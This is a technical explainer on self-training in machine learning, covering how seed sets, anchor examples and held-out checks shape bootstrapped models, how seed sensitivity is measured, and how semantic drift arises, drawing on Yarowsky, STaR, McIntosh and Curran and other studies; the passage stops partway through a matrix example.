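# How Self-Training Depends on Its Seed Data and Trusted Examples

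## How a model learns from its own output, and where human examples enter

Self-training, or bootstrapping, is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns in rounds from labels, solutions or tasks that it produced itself. People supply only a small set of examples, called the seed set, for the first round. Whitney and Sarkar (2012), in *Bootstrapping via Graph Propagation*, credit the idea to work by Scudder in 1965. Self-training is appealing mostly because raw text and recordings are plentiful, while correct labels take people time to produce and worked solutions to hard problems require experts.

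Self-training saves human labeling, but it makes every later label depend on the seed set through a chain of the model's own guesses. Starting with a different handful of examples might therefore have produced a different model. Seed sensitivity is how much the final result changes when the seed set is replaced with another of the same size and kind.

Most versions share one loop:

1. People provide a seed set.
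2. A first model trains on it.
3. The model labels or solves material that nobody has labelled. An answer of this sort, once it serves as a training target, is a pseudo-label.
4. A checker decides which of these self-produced examples to keep. It may be a program, an answer key, a vote among several attempts or another model.
5. A new model trains on the examples that passed, often together with the seed set.
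6. The new model goes back to step 3.

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, give the textbook form for classifiers. There is a labelled set *S* of *m* examples and a far larger unlabelled pool. In each round the current classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the pool examples on which its confidence passes a threshold, and these move into a set *P*. The next classifier *h* then minimises

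$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(h(x),y)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in P}\ell(h(x),\tilde y)\;+\;\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$$

where ℓ measures the error on one example, γ sets the influence of the pseudo-labels, and the last term discourages needlessly complicated classifiers. Each of the two sums is an average over its own set. Ten thousand pseudo-labels therefore weigh, all together, γ times as much as the original ten or twenty examples. Had the formula pooled everything into a single average, the seeds would have all but vanished after a few rounds. The loop stops when the pool is empty or when nothing left in it passes the threshold.

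This version uses the model's own confidence as the checker, which takes little compute but is somewhat circular. Amini and colleagues warn that setting a very high threshold does not solve this, because it relies heavily on a confidence score that may be biased by the small labelled sample the model was trained on.

### Two seed words and the word "drug"

The best-known early form of bootstrapping in language processing comes from *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995). The task is to decide which sense an ambiguous word has each time it occurs, such as whether "drug" means a medicine or a narcotic. Yarowsky tested the method on twelve words, including "drug", but explained it using "plant" (the living thing or the factory). The seed pair for "drug" (trafficking, therapy) comes from a later account, *Bootstrapping Without the Boot* (Eisner and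 Karakos, 2005).

The procedure begins by collecting every sentence that contains "drug", all of them unlabelled. Sentences that also contain "trafficking" get the narcotic label, and sentences that also contain "therapy" get the medical one. Eisner and Karakos skip any sentence in which both seed words occur. This first step usually labels very few sentences. For "plant", with the seed words "life" and "manufacturing", Yarowsky started with 7,538 examples and obtained 82 of one sense and 106 of the other, which left 7,350 unlabelled.

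Next, the program learns a decision list from the few labelled sentences. A decision list is a ranked series of rules, each of which ties one feature of the context to one sense. The score of a rule is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{sense A}\mid\text{feature})}{\Pr(\text{sense B}\mid\text{feature})}$$

with some smoothing, because many features occur with only one of the senses and would otherwise produce a division by zero. To classify a sentence, the program runs down the list and obeys the first rule that applies, ignoring all the rest. If "dealer" keeps turning up in the sentences about trafficking and never in those about therapy, "dealer" becomes a rule for the narcotic sense, though no person proposed it. In the "plant" run the first list already contained "animal", "equipment" and "employee" alongside the two seed words.

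The program then applies the list to all the sentences and keeps the new labels with the highest confidence. Yarowsky selected them with a probability threshold. Eisner and Karakos used a quota. In each round, their program relabelled the whole training set and added the highest-scoring sentences from outside it, 50 at a time until the set reached 500 sentences, and a tenth of the set's size after that. The program then learns a longer list from the larger set. This list can label sentences that contain neither seed word. The program repeats these steps until the labels stop changing.

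This works because nearby words are strong clues to a word's sense, and a word tends to keep one sense throughout a document. Yarowsky used the tendency to keep one sense in an optional step. If several occurrences of "plant" in an article already had the living-thing label, the program could apply that label to the others in the same article, and so learn clues such as "cell" that had never appeared near a seed word.

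Yarowsky's version lets other rules outrank the seed words. In the final list for "plant", the top rules were "plant growth", "car", "plant height" and "union", and the original seed words had dropped down the ranking. A sentence can also lose its label if later evidence lowers the program's confidence in it. Yarowsky counted this flexibility as a strength, since a few misleading seeds need not ruin the outcome. It also allows drift, in which a learned category moves away from the intended one over successive rounds.

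Averaged over the twelve words, the best version labelled 96.5 percent of occurrences correctly. The same kind of classifier, trained with full human labelling and without using the rest of the document, labelled 96.1 percent correctly. Yarowsky's method needed only a couple of words to start, but measuring its accuracy required tens of thousands of human sense labels, which had taken three years to produce.

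### Solutions that reach the right answer

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) uses the same loop with language models. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to write out its reasoning before it answered. They had almost no examples of written reasoning to train on, but they had large sets of questions with known answers. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they started with ten questions with worked solutions, plus 9,741 training questions with answers only.

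In each round, the program places the ten worked examples before a question, and the model imitates them to write a solution and an answer. If the answer matches the key, the solution enters the training set. Otherwise, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint and has to write reasoning that leads to it. Solutions from this second try enter the training set without the hint, as though the model had found them unaided. The program then trains a fresh copy of the original model on all the solutions that passed, and that copy writes the solutions for the next round.

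Zelikman and colleagues restart each round from the original model to avoid overfitting. Because they discard the altered weights, one round can influence the next only through the text it produces. They add the hint because a model trained only on its successes learns nothing from the questions it gets wrong, and it stops improving once it stops solving new ones.

Written as mathematics, the answer key acts as a switch. With question *x*, correct answer *y*, and a written solution *r̂* that ends in the answer *ŷ*, Zelikman and colleagues show that the loop without hints approximates ascent along the gradient

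$$\nabla J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)\,\nabla\log p_M(\hat y_i,\hat r_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

The indicator equals one when the answers match and zero otherwise, so a solution with a wrong answer contributes nothing. The indicator does not depend on the reasoning *r̂*. With five options per question, a guess is right about a fifth of the time, and any faulty reasoning that preceded a correct guess goes into the training set with it.

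The method still worked. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, reached 72.5 percent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, compared with 60.0 percent when it trained on the answers alone. On two-digit addition, its accuracy rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent after one round with hints.

*STaR* remains a standard point of comparison, and *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main iterative baseline. A variant in *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) moves the seed examples from the prompt into the training data. The base model first trains on 1,000 medical questions with full solutions, then writes ten solutions for each of the remaining questions. Each new model trains on the correct ones and the original 1,000. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original solutions, and the researchers discarded those with wrong answers. In work of this kind, only the questions and answers in the seed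 set come from people.

### When the model also writes the tasks

Yarowsky's program and *STaR* both use a fixed set of material that people wrote. Other methods have the model write the problems too. A proposer (some papers call it the challenger) writes tasks, and a solver attempts them. Usually a single model plays both roles under different prompts. The resulting stream of tasks, which changes as the solver improves, is called a self-generated curriculum.

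Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, lay the loop out in five steps for a task about computer code, in which the solver must predict what a program will print:

1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the true output.
3. A gate admits the task to the training pool only if the program runs without error and gives the same output twice.
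4. The solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output.
5. Both roles receive a reward, and training updates the model.

The solver's reward can be as simple as one for a correct prediction and zero for a wrong one. The proposer's reward is harder to design, because a task is useful only if it is neither trivial nor impossible for the solver. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the solver attempts each task several times. The proposer earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's average success rate, except that it earns nothing when *s* is exactly 0 or 1. For example, if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75. Pu and colleagues use 1 − *s* without the exception, so a task that the solver never gets right earns the most.

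Some systems update the proposer and solver together, while others alternate between them. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) freezes the solver while the proposer trains, then trains the solver on the tasks the proposer generated. With either method, hard tasks become easy as the solver improves, their reward falls, and the proposer has to find harder ones.

Very little human data is visible in such a loop. Zhao and colleagues gave theirs one program, a function that returns its input unchanged, and note that the model could have started without it. After that, the proposer saw samples of its own earlier tasks. People still chose the programming language, the prompts, the validity rules and the reward. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the whole field in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*: people spend less effort on each training example but still supply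 objectives, tools, initial data and independent audits.

### Three jobs for a human example

Trusted examples are examples whose labels people have vetted. Researchers can use them in any of these loops in three ways. They can use them as the seed set that starts the loop, keep using them in every round as anchor examples, or hold them out of training and use them to check the result. The same examples may serve more than one of these purposes, and researchers do not always report which.

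| | Starts the loop | Stays in every round | Held out to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarowsky | A few seed words for each sense | Nothing; later rules can displace the seed words | Hand-tagged sentences |
| Zelikman and colleagues, CommonsenseQA | Ten worked solutions | The same ten in the prompt, and the answers to 9,741 questions | 1,221 development questions |
| Zhao and colleagues | One trivial program | Nothing | Public coding and mathematics tests |

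Designers choose whether seeds also serve as anchors, and the choice varies even among versions of a single algorithm. In *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, Abney (2004) treats the hand-given labels as "indelible", so the program may relabel anything except the original examples. Whitney and Sarkar add the seed rules back to every new decision list. Anchors can also come from outside the seed set. In *CompassPlay* (2026), a fixed collection of programming problems with reference solutions shapes the proposer's reward in every round but never appears in the proposer's prompts. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a system, R-Few, that uses labelled examples both to guide the writing of tasks and to train the solver.

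The effect of swapping human examples depends on how they are used. If a researcher swaps only the examples that start the loop, any difference in the final model must have persisted or grown through the later rounds, so the experiment tests how long the starting examples keep influencing the model. Swapping anchor examples changes the training in every round, and the outcome depends on how many anchors there are and how heavily they are weighted, as well as which ones they are. Swapping the held-out examples changes the score but not the model, so it helps show how much measurement error the score contains.

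These roles are easy to confuse in practice. *STaR* by default keeps its ten worked examples in the prompt throughout, so replacing them changes both the start and the anchor. To isolate the start, one would have to drop the examples from the prompt after the first round, an option that Zelikman and colleagues discuss. Held-out data can also influence training. If researchers stop at the round that scores best on their check set, they have used that set to choose the model, and its score on the set will overstate its accuracy. Whitney and Sarkar address another source of overstatement by also reporting accuracy on only those test examples that the seed rules could not have labelled by themselves.

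### Seed set and random seed

"Seed" also has an unrelated meaning in computing. A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the training data or the words it samples in a solution. Two runs can use the same seed set but different random seeds, or the reverse.

The distinction hardly matters in Abney's account of the decision-list method, because the learner is deterministic and the same labelled examples always yield the same classifier. Yarowsky's original program, however, randomly shifted its confidence threshold to dislodge bad rules. For one of the methods they compare, Whitney and Sarkar average over ten random initialisations with the same seed rules, so the variation among those runs comes only from the random seed.

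With language models, the effect of the seed examples can be hard to separate from the effect of the random seed. Zhong and colleagues draw their 1,000 seed examples at random from about 9,300. If a random seed controls that draw, changing it selects a new set of examples and may also change the sampling and the training order. Researchers can't attribute a difference between two such runs to the examples until someone has rerun the same examples with several random seeds and measured how much the results vary.

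## How seed sensitivity is measured and how large it is

The procedure for measuring seed sensitivity is easy to describe and expensive to carry out:

1. Define a pool of possible seed examples and draw several seed sets of equal size from it.
2. Run the whole loop from each seed set, with the same unlabelled material, number of rounds and test.
3. Repeat each of these runs with several random seeds.
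4. Split the variance of the final scores into a part due to the seed set and a part due to the random seed.

Measuring seed sensitivity requires running the self-training loop to its end, because a difference in results between two seed sets after the first round may grow, shrink or vanish by the last.

Write the score of run *j* from seed set *i* as

$$y_{ij}=\mu+s_i+e_{ij}$$

where μ is the overall average, *s* is the shift that comes with that seed set, and *e* is whatever else moved that particular run. If the shifts have variance σ<sub>s</sub>² and the remainders have variance σ<sub>r</sub>², a single run has variance σ<sub>s</sub>² + σ<sub>r</sub>². With *r* runs per seed set, the estimates are

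$$\hat\sigma_r^2=\text{average variance within a seed set},\qquad \hat\sigma_s^2=\text{variance of the seed-set means}-\frac{\hat\sigma_r^2}{r}$$

The subtraction is there because the means of a few runs would differ slightly by luck even if the seed set made no difference.

Here is an example with invented scores:

| Seed set | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
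| B | 60 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| C | 75 | 74 | 76 | 75 |
| D | 66 | 68 | 67 | 67 |

Within each seed set, the three scores have a variance of 1, so the random seed contributes a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The four means have a variance of 35.7. Subtracting the 1/3 that the random seed adds to this variance leaves 35.3, so the seed set contributes a standard deviation of about 5.9 points. A researcher with only seed set B could have run the loop a hundred times and reported 61 with a tiny margin of error, without learning that another seed set leads to 75.

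Four seed sets are enough to show that the choice matters in this example, but too few to estimate the size of the effect well. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval around the 5.9-point estimate runs from roughly 3 to 22 points. Ten seed sets would narrow the interval to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. With a fixed budget, drawing more seed sets is therefore better than repeating each one many times. Two runs on each of six seed sets, twelve in total, would estimate the average score with a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 for the design in the table, and would still separate the two sources of variation.

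A random seed controls several choices at once. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, measure the effect of each choice separately for text classifiers that learn from few labels, without any self-training. They vary one choice while holding everything else fixed and take the standard deviation of the scores. They repeat this under many other settings of everything else and average the standard deviations.

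That last step changes the result. For the language model Flan-T5 on a sentiment test, varying the order of the examples under one fixed setting gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points, more than the 2.2 points from varying everything at once. Averaged over many settings, the standard deviation was 0.9 points. With another model, Zephyr-7B, a single fixed setting understated the effect of the choice of examples (0.4 points, compared with 0.7 on average). Such factors interact, and *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) also notes this for the choice and order of examples. For self-training, this is a reason to repeat every seed set, not just one, with several random seeds, as in the invented table.

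Pecher and colleagues turn the result into an importance score. They take the average standard deviation caused by one factor, subtract the standard deviation caused by everything else, and divide by the total. A score above zero means that the factor outweighs all the others combined. For Zephyr-7B on the sentiment test, the importance of which examples went into the prompt fell from 0.39 with two examples per class to 0.02 with ten. However, the full method took 1,000 training runs to examine a single factor in small fine-tuned classifiers, which is far too many for a language model that trains over several rounds.

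Some designs need fewer training runs. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a study of how to select training text, reports three random selections at one training seed and three training seeds at one selection. The spread was at most 0.56 points across selections and similar across training seeds. Each self-training experiment below varies either the seed set or the random seed, but not both.

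### Ten seed sets and two algorithms

The clearest early measurement comes from *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009). The task was to grow lists of biomedical words from the abstracts in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. Each of the ten categories, which included diseases, drugs, cell lines and mutations, started from five seed words. For tumours, the hand-picked five were "lymphoma", "sarcoma", "melanoma", "neuroblastoma" and "osteosarcoma".

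The program collects the contexts in which the seed words occur, where a context is the two words on either side. It uses the best contexts to find new words, adds five of them to the list and starts again. After 200 rounds the list holds 1,000 words. Two experts judged whether the words belonged to their category, and precision is the share of words that did.

McIntosh and Curran compared two algorithms. BASILISK prefers words with strong evidence for one category and little for the others, which tends to favour rare words. WMEB (weighted mutual exclusion bootstrapping), their own earlier design, drops contexts that match several categories in the same round and keeps using good contexts found early.

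They then drew ten random seed sets from each of two pools of words that the experts had already accepted as correct. The shared pool held words that either algorithm had found, and the exclusive pool held words that only one of them had found. The table gives precision over the first 100 words, averaged over the ten categories.

| Algorithm and pool | Hand-picked seeds | Random seeds, mean | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
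|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASILISK, shared | 80.5 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 78.8 | 7.31 |
| WMEB, shared | 88.1 | 87.1 | 79.3 | 93.5 | 5.97 |
| BASILISK, exclusive | 80.5 | 67.1 | 56.7 | 83.5 | 9.75 |
| WMEB, exclusive | 88.1 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 95.4 | 3.71 |

Every seed word in the shared pool was a genuine member of its category, yet exchanging one set for another changed BASILISK's precision by as much as 20.5 points and WMEB's by as much as 14.2. The spread for any single category was probably wider, because averaging over ten categories evens out some of the variation. Little of the spread comes from random-seed variance, since both algorithms rank their candidates by fixed rules. WMEB's standard deviation was 5.97 points with one seed pool and 3.71 with the other, so a figure for seed sensitivity describes a method together with its seed pool.

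With BASILISK, the experts' own seeds beat the random average by more than 12 points in both pools, and in the shared pool they beat even the best random set. With WMEB, they scored 1.0 point above the random average in the shared pool and 3.5 points below it in the exclusive one. McIntosh and Curran write that random correct seeds often outperform carefully chosen ones. The random average beat the experts' seeds in one row of the table, and the best of the ten random sets beat them in three.

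The seeds hand-picked by experts look better on longer lists. In a later test with ten random seed sets, WMEB's precision on words 401 to 600 averaged 66.8 percent and never exceeded 74.5 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for the hand-picked seeds. The advantage of the hand-picked seeds grew as the run went on.

The choice of seeds affects comparisons between algorithms. WMEB led BASILISK by 7.6 points with the hand-picked seeds and by 18.8 points with random seeds from the shared pool. An experimenter who used only the hand-picked seeds would have identified the better algorithm but badly underestimated its lead.

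A seed set's precision with one algorithm was a poor guide to its precision with the other, so knowing which seed sets were good could not have corrected for this. Across the ten sets, precision under one algorithm accounted for only 13 percent of the variance under the other (R² = 0.13). With so few sets, R² would have to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so a moderate link may have gone unnoticed.

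Precision also misses part of the effect, because two equally accurate lists can contain different words. McIntosh and Curran compared each list with the other nine for the same category. Among the first 100 words, BASILISK's lists overlapped by only 18 percent and WMEB's by 44 percent. Among the first 500, they overlapped by 39 and 47 percent. For anyone who wants the list itself, this is a large difference even when precision hardly changes.

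### Voting over many seed sets

If different seed sets lead to different mistakes, a word found from many seed sets is more likely to be right. McIntosh and Curran based a remedy on this idea, using bagging, which combines models trained on different samples. They ran the loop from 50 random seed sets and ranked each word by how many of the 50 resulting lists contained it. They broke ties in favor of the word that any run had found earliest.

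With seeds drawn from the vetted words, BASILISK's precision over the first 1,000 words rose from 66.7 to 78.2 percent. WMEB's overall precision stayed at 78.6 percent, although it rose from 90.3 to 95.1 on the first 200 words and fell from 82.3 to 79.7 on words 401 to 600. McIntosh and Curran think BASILISK gained more because it varied more. However, the procedure needed about 2,100 vetted words, while the ordinary method needs 50.

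They therefore tried a version with no extra human input. The loop ran once from the 50 hand-picked words, and the program then drew 50 new seed sets from that run's output, mistakes included. The best sampling method favoured words near the top of the list of 500, choosing the word at rank *r* with probability proportional to 1/*r* + 1/(*r*+1) + … + 1/500. A word at rank 1 was about four times as likely to become a seed as a word at rank 100.

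For WMEB, this worked better than the vetted seeds had. Precision over 1,000 words reached 81.0 percent, and on the last 200 words it rose from 62.0 to 72.1 percent. For BASILISK, all four ways of drawing seeds that were tested gave lower precision, between 56.3 and 65.1 percent, than the 66.7 percent from a single run with the hand-picked words. This is probably because BASILISK's first list contained more errors, so more of the new seeds were wrong. Voting can cancel only mistakes that differ from run to run, so an error shared by many of the seed sets remains.

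Voting also did not stop the lists from drifting towards the end. For that, McIntosh and Curran added a similarity filter to WMEB. For each candidate word *t*, it computes

$$\text{drift}(t)=\frac{\text{similarity of } t \text{ to the first } n \text{ words in the list}}{\text{similarity of } t \text{ to the last } m \text{ words added}}$$

where two words are similar if they occur in similar contexts. A low value means that the candidate resembles what the list has lately become more than what it was at the start. The program discards candidates below 0.2. With *n* = 100 and *m* = 5, precision on the last 200 words rose from 62.0 to 79.3 percent, and over all 1,000 words from 78.6 to 82.8.

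Applying the same filter after the run had finished did not improve the results, because the wrong words had already brought in others. Comparing candidates with the five seeds alone was also not enough. The filter needed a longer stretch of early output, so it relied on the program's first guesses as well as on human examples.

The filter made WMEB somewhat less dependent on its seeds. Over ten random seed sets, the standard deviation of accuracy on the first 200 words fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points, and the worst result rose from 73.3 to 78.0 percent. On words 401 to 600, the filter raised average accuracy from 66.8 to 73.1 percent, but the standard deviation hardly changed, from 4.7 to 4.5 points.

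### Loops in which the choice of seeds hardly matters

Other systems show far smaller effects. *DataEvolver* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites raw training data for language models. A language model reads 20 seed examples and a sample of the raw data, then describes the fields, format and amount of explanation that good data should have. It plans processing steps, tries them on a small sample, and revises the plan after comparing the output with the seeds, which therefore also serve as anchor examples. The finished steps then run over the full raw data, and a model trains on 5,000 of the resulting examples. This process is related to self-training but is not a typical case, because the loop improves the processing steps rather than the model that trains on their output.

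Deng and colleagues ran the whole procedure from three different sets of 20 seeds and tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks. The standard deviation across the seed sets ranged from 0.15 points on two tests, one of school mathematics and one of science questions, to 0.85 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They report only one score per seed set and test, so the effects of the seed set and the random seed can't be separated. Neither seems to have changed the results much, since their combined effect was less than a point, but three seed sets give only a rough estimate of the spread.

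Cutting the number of seeds from 20 to 5 lowered the score on all seven tests, by 1.1 points on average. The largest drops were on MATH, from 67.7 to 65.0, and on ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of science questions, from 92.0 to 90.2. Both drops exceed the spread among the 20-seed sets. But Deng and colleagues report only one set of five, and smaller sets usually vary more, so part of the drop may come from those particular examples. The loss is still small compared with the gain from the procedure, since training on the raw data gave 52.3 on MATH.

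The model scored 67.7 on MATH with seeds from MATH itself and 66.8 with seeds from a different dataset, GSM8K, which contains school word problems. That gap is about as large as the one between two random draws.

The contrast with the biomedical lists probably arises because the seeds have different roles. In McIntosh and Curran's loop, the program's only information about what a tumour is comes from five seed words. The seeds in *DataEvolver* convey a format and a standard of quality, while the subject matter comes from raw data that stays the same whichever seeds a person picks.

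Plentiful unlabelled material and a capable starting model can have a similar effect. In *Computational Baby Learning*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2014) trained an aeroplane detector from two labelled images and about 20,000 online videos, using a neural network already trained to recognise many other kinds of object. Ten random pairs of images gave an average precision between 66.8 and 70.4, with a mean of 68.5. A pair the researchers had chosen as typical gave 68.9. The number of seed images mattered somewhat more than which ones were used, with means of 66.8 for one image and 70.7 for five. The researchers ran this test only on aeroplanes because of the computation it required.

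### How an untrained model can appear to improve

A difference of one or two points between seed sets is meaningful only if the measurement error is smaller than that. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested for such error in language models that train on their own solutions to mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, for three rounds. Some runs kept solutions that matched the answer key, as in *STaR*, and others kept solutions that agreed with a majority vote among the model's own attempts. Comparison runs used solutions from a much larger model. A frozen copy of the original model also went through the same evaluation. Because this copy was never trained, any improvement in its score had to be measurement error.

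Xu and colleagues evaluated a frozen model twice on 200 problems, with one answer per problem and random sampling switched off. The model seemed to gain six problems and lose nine, mainly because the server processes requests in batches, which can change the output. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. When they scored each problem by its success rate over 128 attempts, the frozen model showed no gains and one loss.

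A more ambitious measure, meant to detect new ability, counts the problems that the original model failed in all 128 attempts and the trained model solved at least once. This is misleading because an unchanged model can appear to improve by chance. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has about a 53 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row and about a 47 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. So about one time in four, an unchanged model will appear to have learned this problem. In one comparison, the frozen copy "learned" 7 of the 25 competition problems that it had failed before.

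All seven false gains were single lucky answers, which suggests requiring two successes. On that one comparison, the stricter rule eliminated the false gains. But when Xu and colleagues applied it to 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, it still produced false gains at a rate of 5.8 percent. A majority-vote run had scored 4.8 percent by the same rule, which would have looked like real progress if the false-gain rate were assumed to be zero.

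A statistic's null is the value it takes when nothing has changed. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers have to measure the null repeatedly. With four evaluations of the untrained model, their estimate could fall anywhere between 2.2 and 9.8 percent, depending on which four they used. They needed nine to get reliably within two percentage points of the value from all eleven. These evaluations may not require extra testing, because every training run starts from the same untrained model and researchers usually test it at that point anyway.

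The final analysis dropped the success threshold and tested each problem against 1,408 pooled attempts by the untrained model. It produced no false gains in eleven checks. By this test, training on the larger model's solutions improved performance on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model almost never solved, while self-training improved performance on none to two. On a separate set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the run that used the answer key raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but lost 106 problems that the model had solved before, compared with a typical loss of eight for a frozen model.

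Changing only the random seed could also turn a gain into a loss. Three majority-vote runs changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points on the middling problems, and another three by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points on competition problems. The runs with the answer key varied less, with gains of 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points. In a reinforcement-learning version with a majority-vote reward, three runs used the same competition-level training problems in the same order. All three ended in endless repetition, after one, two and three updates respectively.

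The usual margin of error, computed by resampling test problems, would have missed most of this variation. For one majority-vote run, it gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79 for the ratio of problems lost to problems gained. Across three random seeds, the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53, a spread about three times as wide. Xu and colleagues used no worked examples in their prompts, so this whole spread would be present even without changing any seed examples.

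Seed sensitivity differs so much between systems that a figure measured on one can't be applied to another. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the standard deviation across three random seeds was at most 1.2 points on every benchmark. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, trained a model on 24 of its own plans, which an outside program had checked. Before training, the model solved one of 80 new planning problems. After training on the same 24 plans with eight different random seeds, it solved between 45 and 70, a range of 31 percentage points.

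Salas also tested whether it helped to have the outside program choose the training plans instead of the model. With one random seed, the difference looked clear, at 102 of 160 problems solved compared with 69. Over eight new random seeds, the program's choice did clearly better twice and clearly worse once, with no clear difference in the other five. Testing only the first seed would have led a researcher to attribute to the choice of training data an effect that depended on the random seed.

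Fine-tuning without self-training can be just as unsteady. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three random seeds gave scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any change to the data or training recipe had produced. Testing on small benchmarks adds more noise, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends averaging at least ten evaluation runs.

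### Results from a single seed set

A single seed set can show that a method works from at least that start, if the gain is large, holds up over several random seeds and exceeds what a frozen model shows. Yarowsky's 96.5 percent is evidence of this kind. It is an average over twelve words, each with different seeds, so it does not depend on one lucky pair. But it does not measure how much the result for "plant" would change with seeds other than "life" and "manufacturing".

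One seed set cannot show how well a method usually does. With a standard deviation of 7.3 points, as BASILISK had in the shared pool, the result from one randomly chosen seed set will differ from the method's average by more than 7 points about a third of the time. Using more random seeds or more test questions does not reduce this error, because every run still starts from the same examples.

Comparisons between methods need the same caution. Giving both methods the same seed set removes the effect of seed choice only if they respond to seeds in the same way, and BASILISK and WMEB mostly did not. A comparison from one seed set can therefore support a claim about that seed set, or about a gap much wider than any plausible spread across seed sets. It can support a claim that one method is better by three points only if the spread for both methods is known to be well below that.

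How researchers choose their seed set also affects the score they report. A carefully chosen set, unlike a random one, gives a score that reflects the skill of whoever chose it as well as the method. Trying several sets and reporting only the best is more misleading. When McIntosh and Curran ran BASILISK with ten random seed sets, the best set reached 78.8 percent precision, but the average was 68.3 percent.

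## How early errors spread and why a long run can forget its seeds

Drift often begins with a correct but ambiguous item. McIntosh and Curran give the example of a program that collects women's first names. "Iris" and "Rose" belong on the list, but both are also flowers, so some of their contexts come from writing about gardens. The program uses those contexts to look for more names and finds, say, "tulip". Unlike "Rose", "tulip" occurs only in flower contexts, so the evidence for flowers is stronger in the next round. The program doesn't catch the error because it checks only whether each new word shares contexts with words already on the list. Language-processing researchers call this semantic drift.

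A vague pattern can cause drift even when the seeds are clear. *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms* (Komachi, Kudo and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that collects tourist destinations, starting from "Geneva" and "Bali". It learns that both occur near "pictures" and "photos", and a few rounds later it adds "Britney Spears".

The problem tends to get worse as the list grows. BASILISK, one of the two algorithms that McIntosh and Curran tested, uses only its highest-ranked patterns in each round. General patterns match more of the words on a longer list and displace the precise patterns found early. With the hand-picked seeds, BASILISK's precision fell from 76.3 percent on the first 200 words to 67.8 percent on words 401 to 600 and 58.3 percent on the last 200.

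Rules that produce many labels at once also multiply mistakes. In *Inducing Domain-specific Semantic Class Taggers from (Almost) Nothing*, Huang and Riloff (2010) worked with posts from a veterinary message board, where "lab" can mean a Labrador or a laboratory. One of their rules copied a new label to every occurrence of the same word in a discussion thread, much as Yarowsky's program did within a document, so one wrong label could become a dozen. They applied the rule only when the classifier's confidence score was at least 2.5, while the threshold for ordinary labels started at 2.0 and fell to 1.0 during the run. They also required enough of the word's other occurrences to point to the same class.

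Huang and Riloff trained classifiers for several classes together and used each confident example of a disease as a negative example for animals, drugs and the other classes. This gave each classifier evidence against words outside its class. McIntosh and Curran also used competing categories, and added four that they did not want to collect, such as amino acids and organisms, because such words were known to cause drift.

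### From "cat" to "Ford" in four rounds

Komachi and colleagues explain drift mathematically, using a simplified version of Espresso, an algorithm for extracting relations such as "part of" from text. Espresso treats a pattern as reliable if it occurs with reliable terms, and a term as reliable if it occurs with reliable patterns. The simplified version turns this circular definition into a loop:

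1. Give each seed term a score of 1 and every other term a score of 0.
2. Score each pattern by adding up the scores of the terms it matches.
3. Score each term by adding up the scores of the patterns that match it.
4. Rescale the scores and return to step 2.

Let *M* be a table with a row for each pattern and a column for each term. Komachi and colleagues fill it with a measure of how much more often a pattern and a term occur together than chance would predict. In the invented example below, an entry is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

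| | cat | dog | jaguar | Ford | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "feed the X" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "a wild X" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "drive a X" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "X dealer" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Step 2 multiplies the term scores by *M*, and step 3 multiplies the result by *M* with its rows and columns exchanged, written *M*ᵀ. One round therefore multiplies the scores by

$$A=M^{\mathsf T}M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\1&0&3&2&2\\0&0&2&2&2\\0&0&2&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

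Each entry off the diagonal counts the patterns that two terms share. "Jaguar" shares one pattern with "cat" and two with "Ford".

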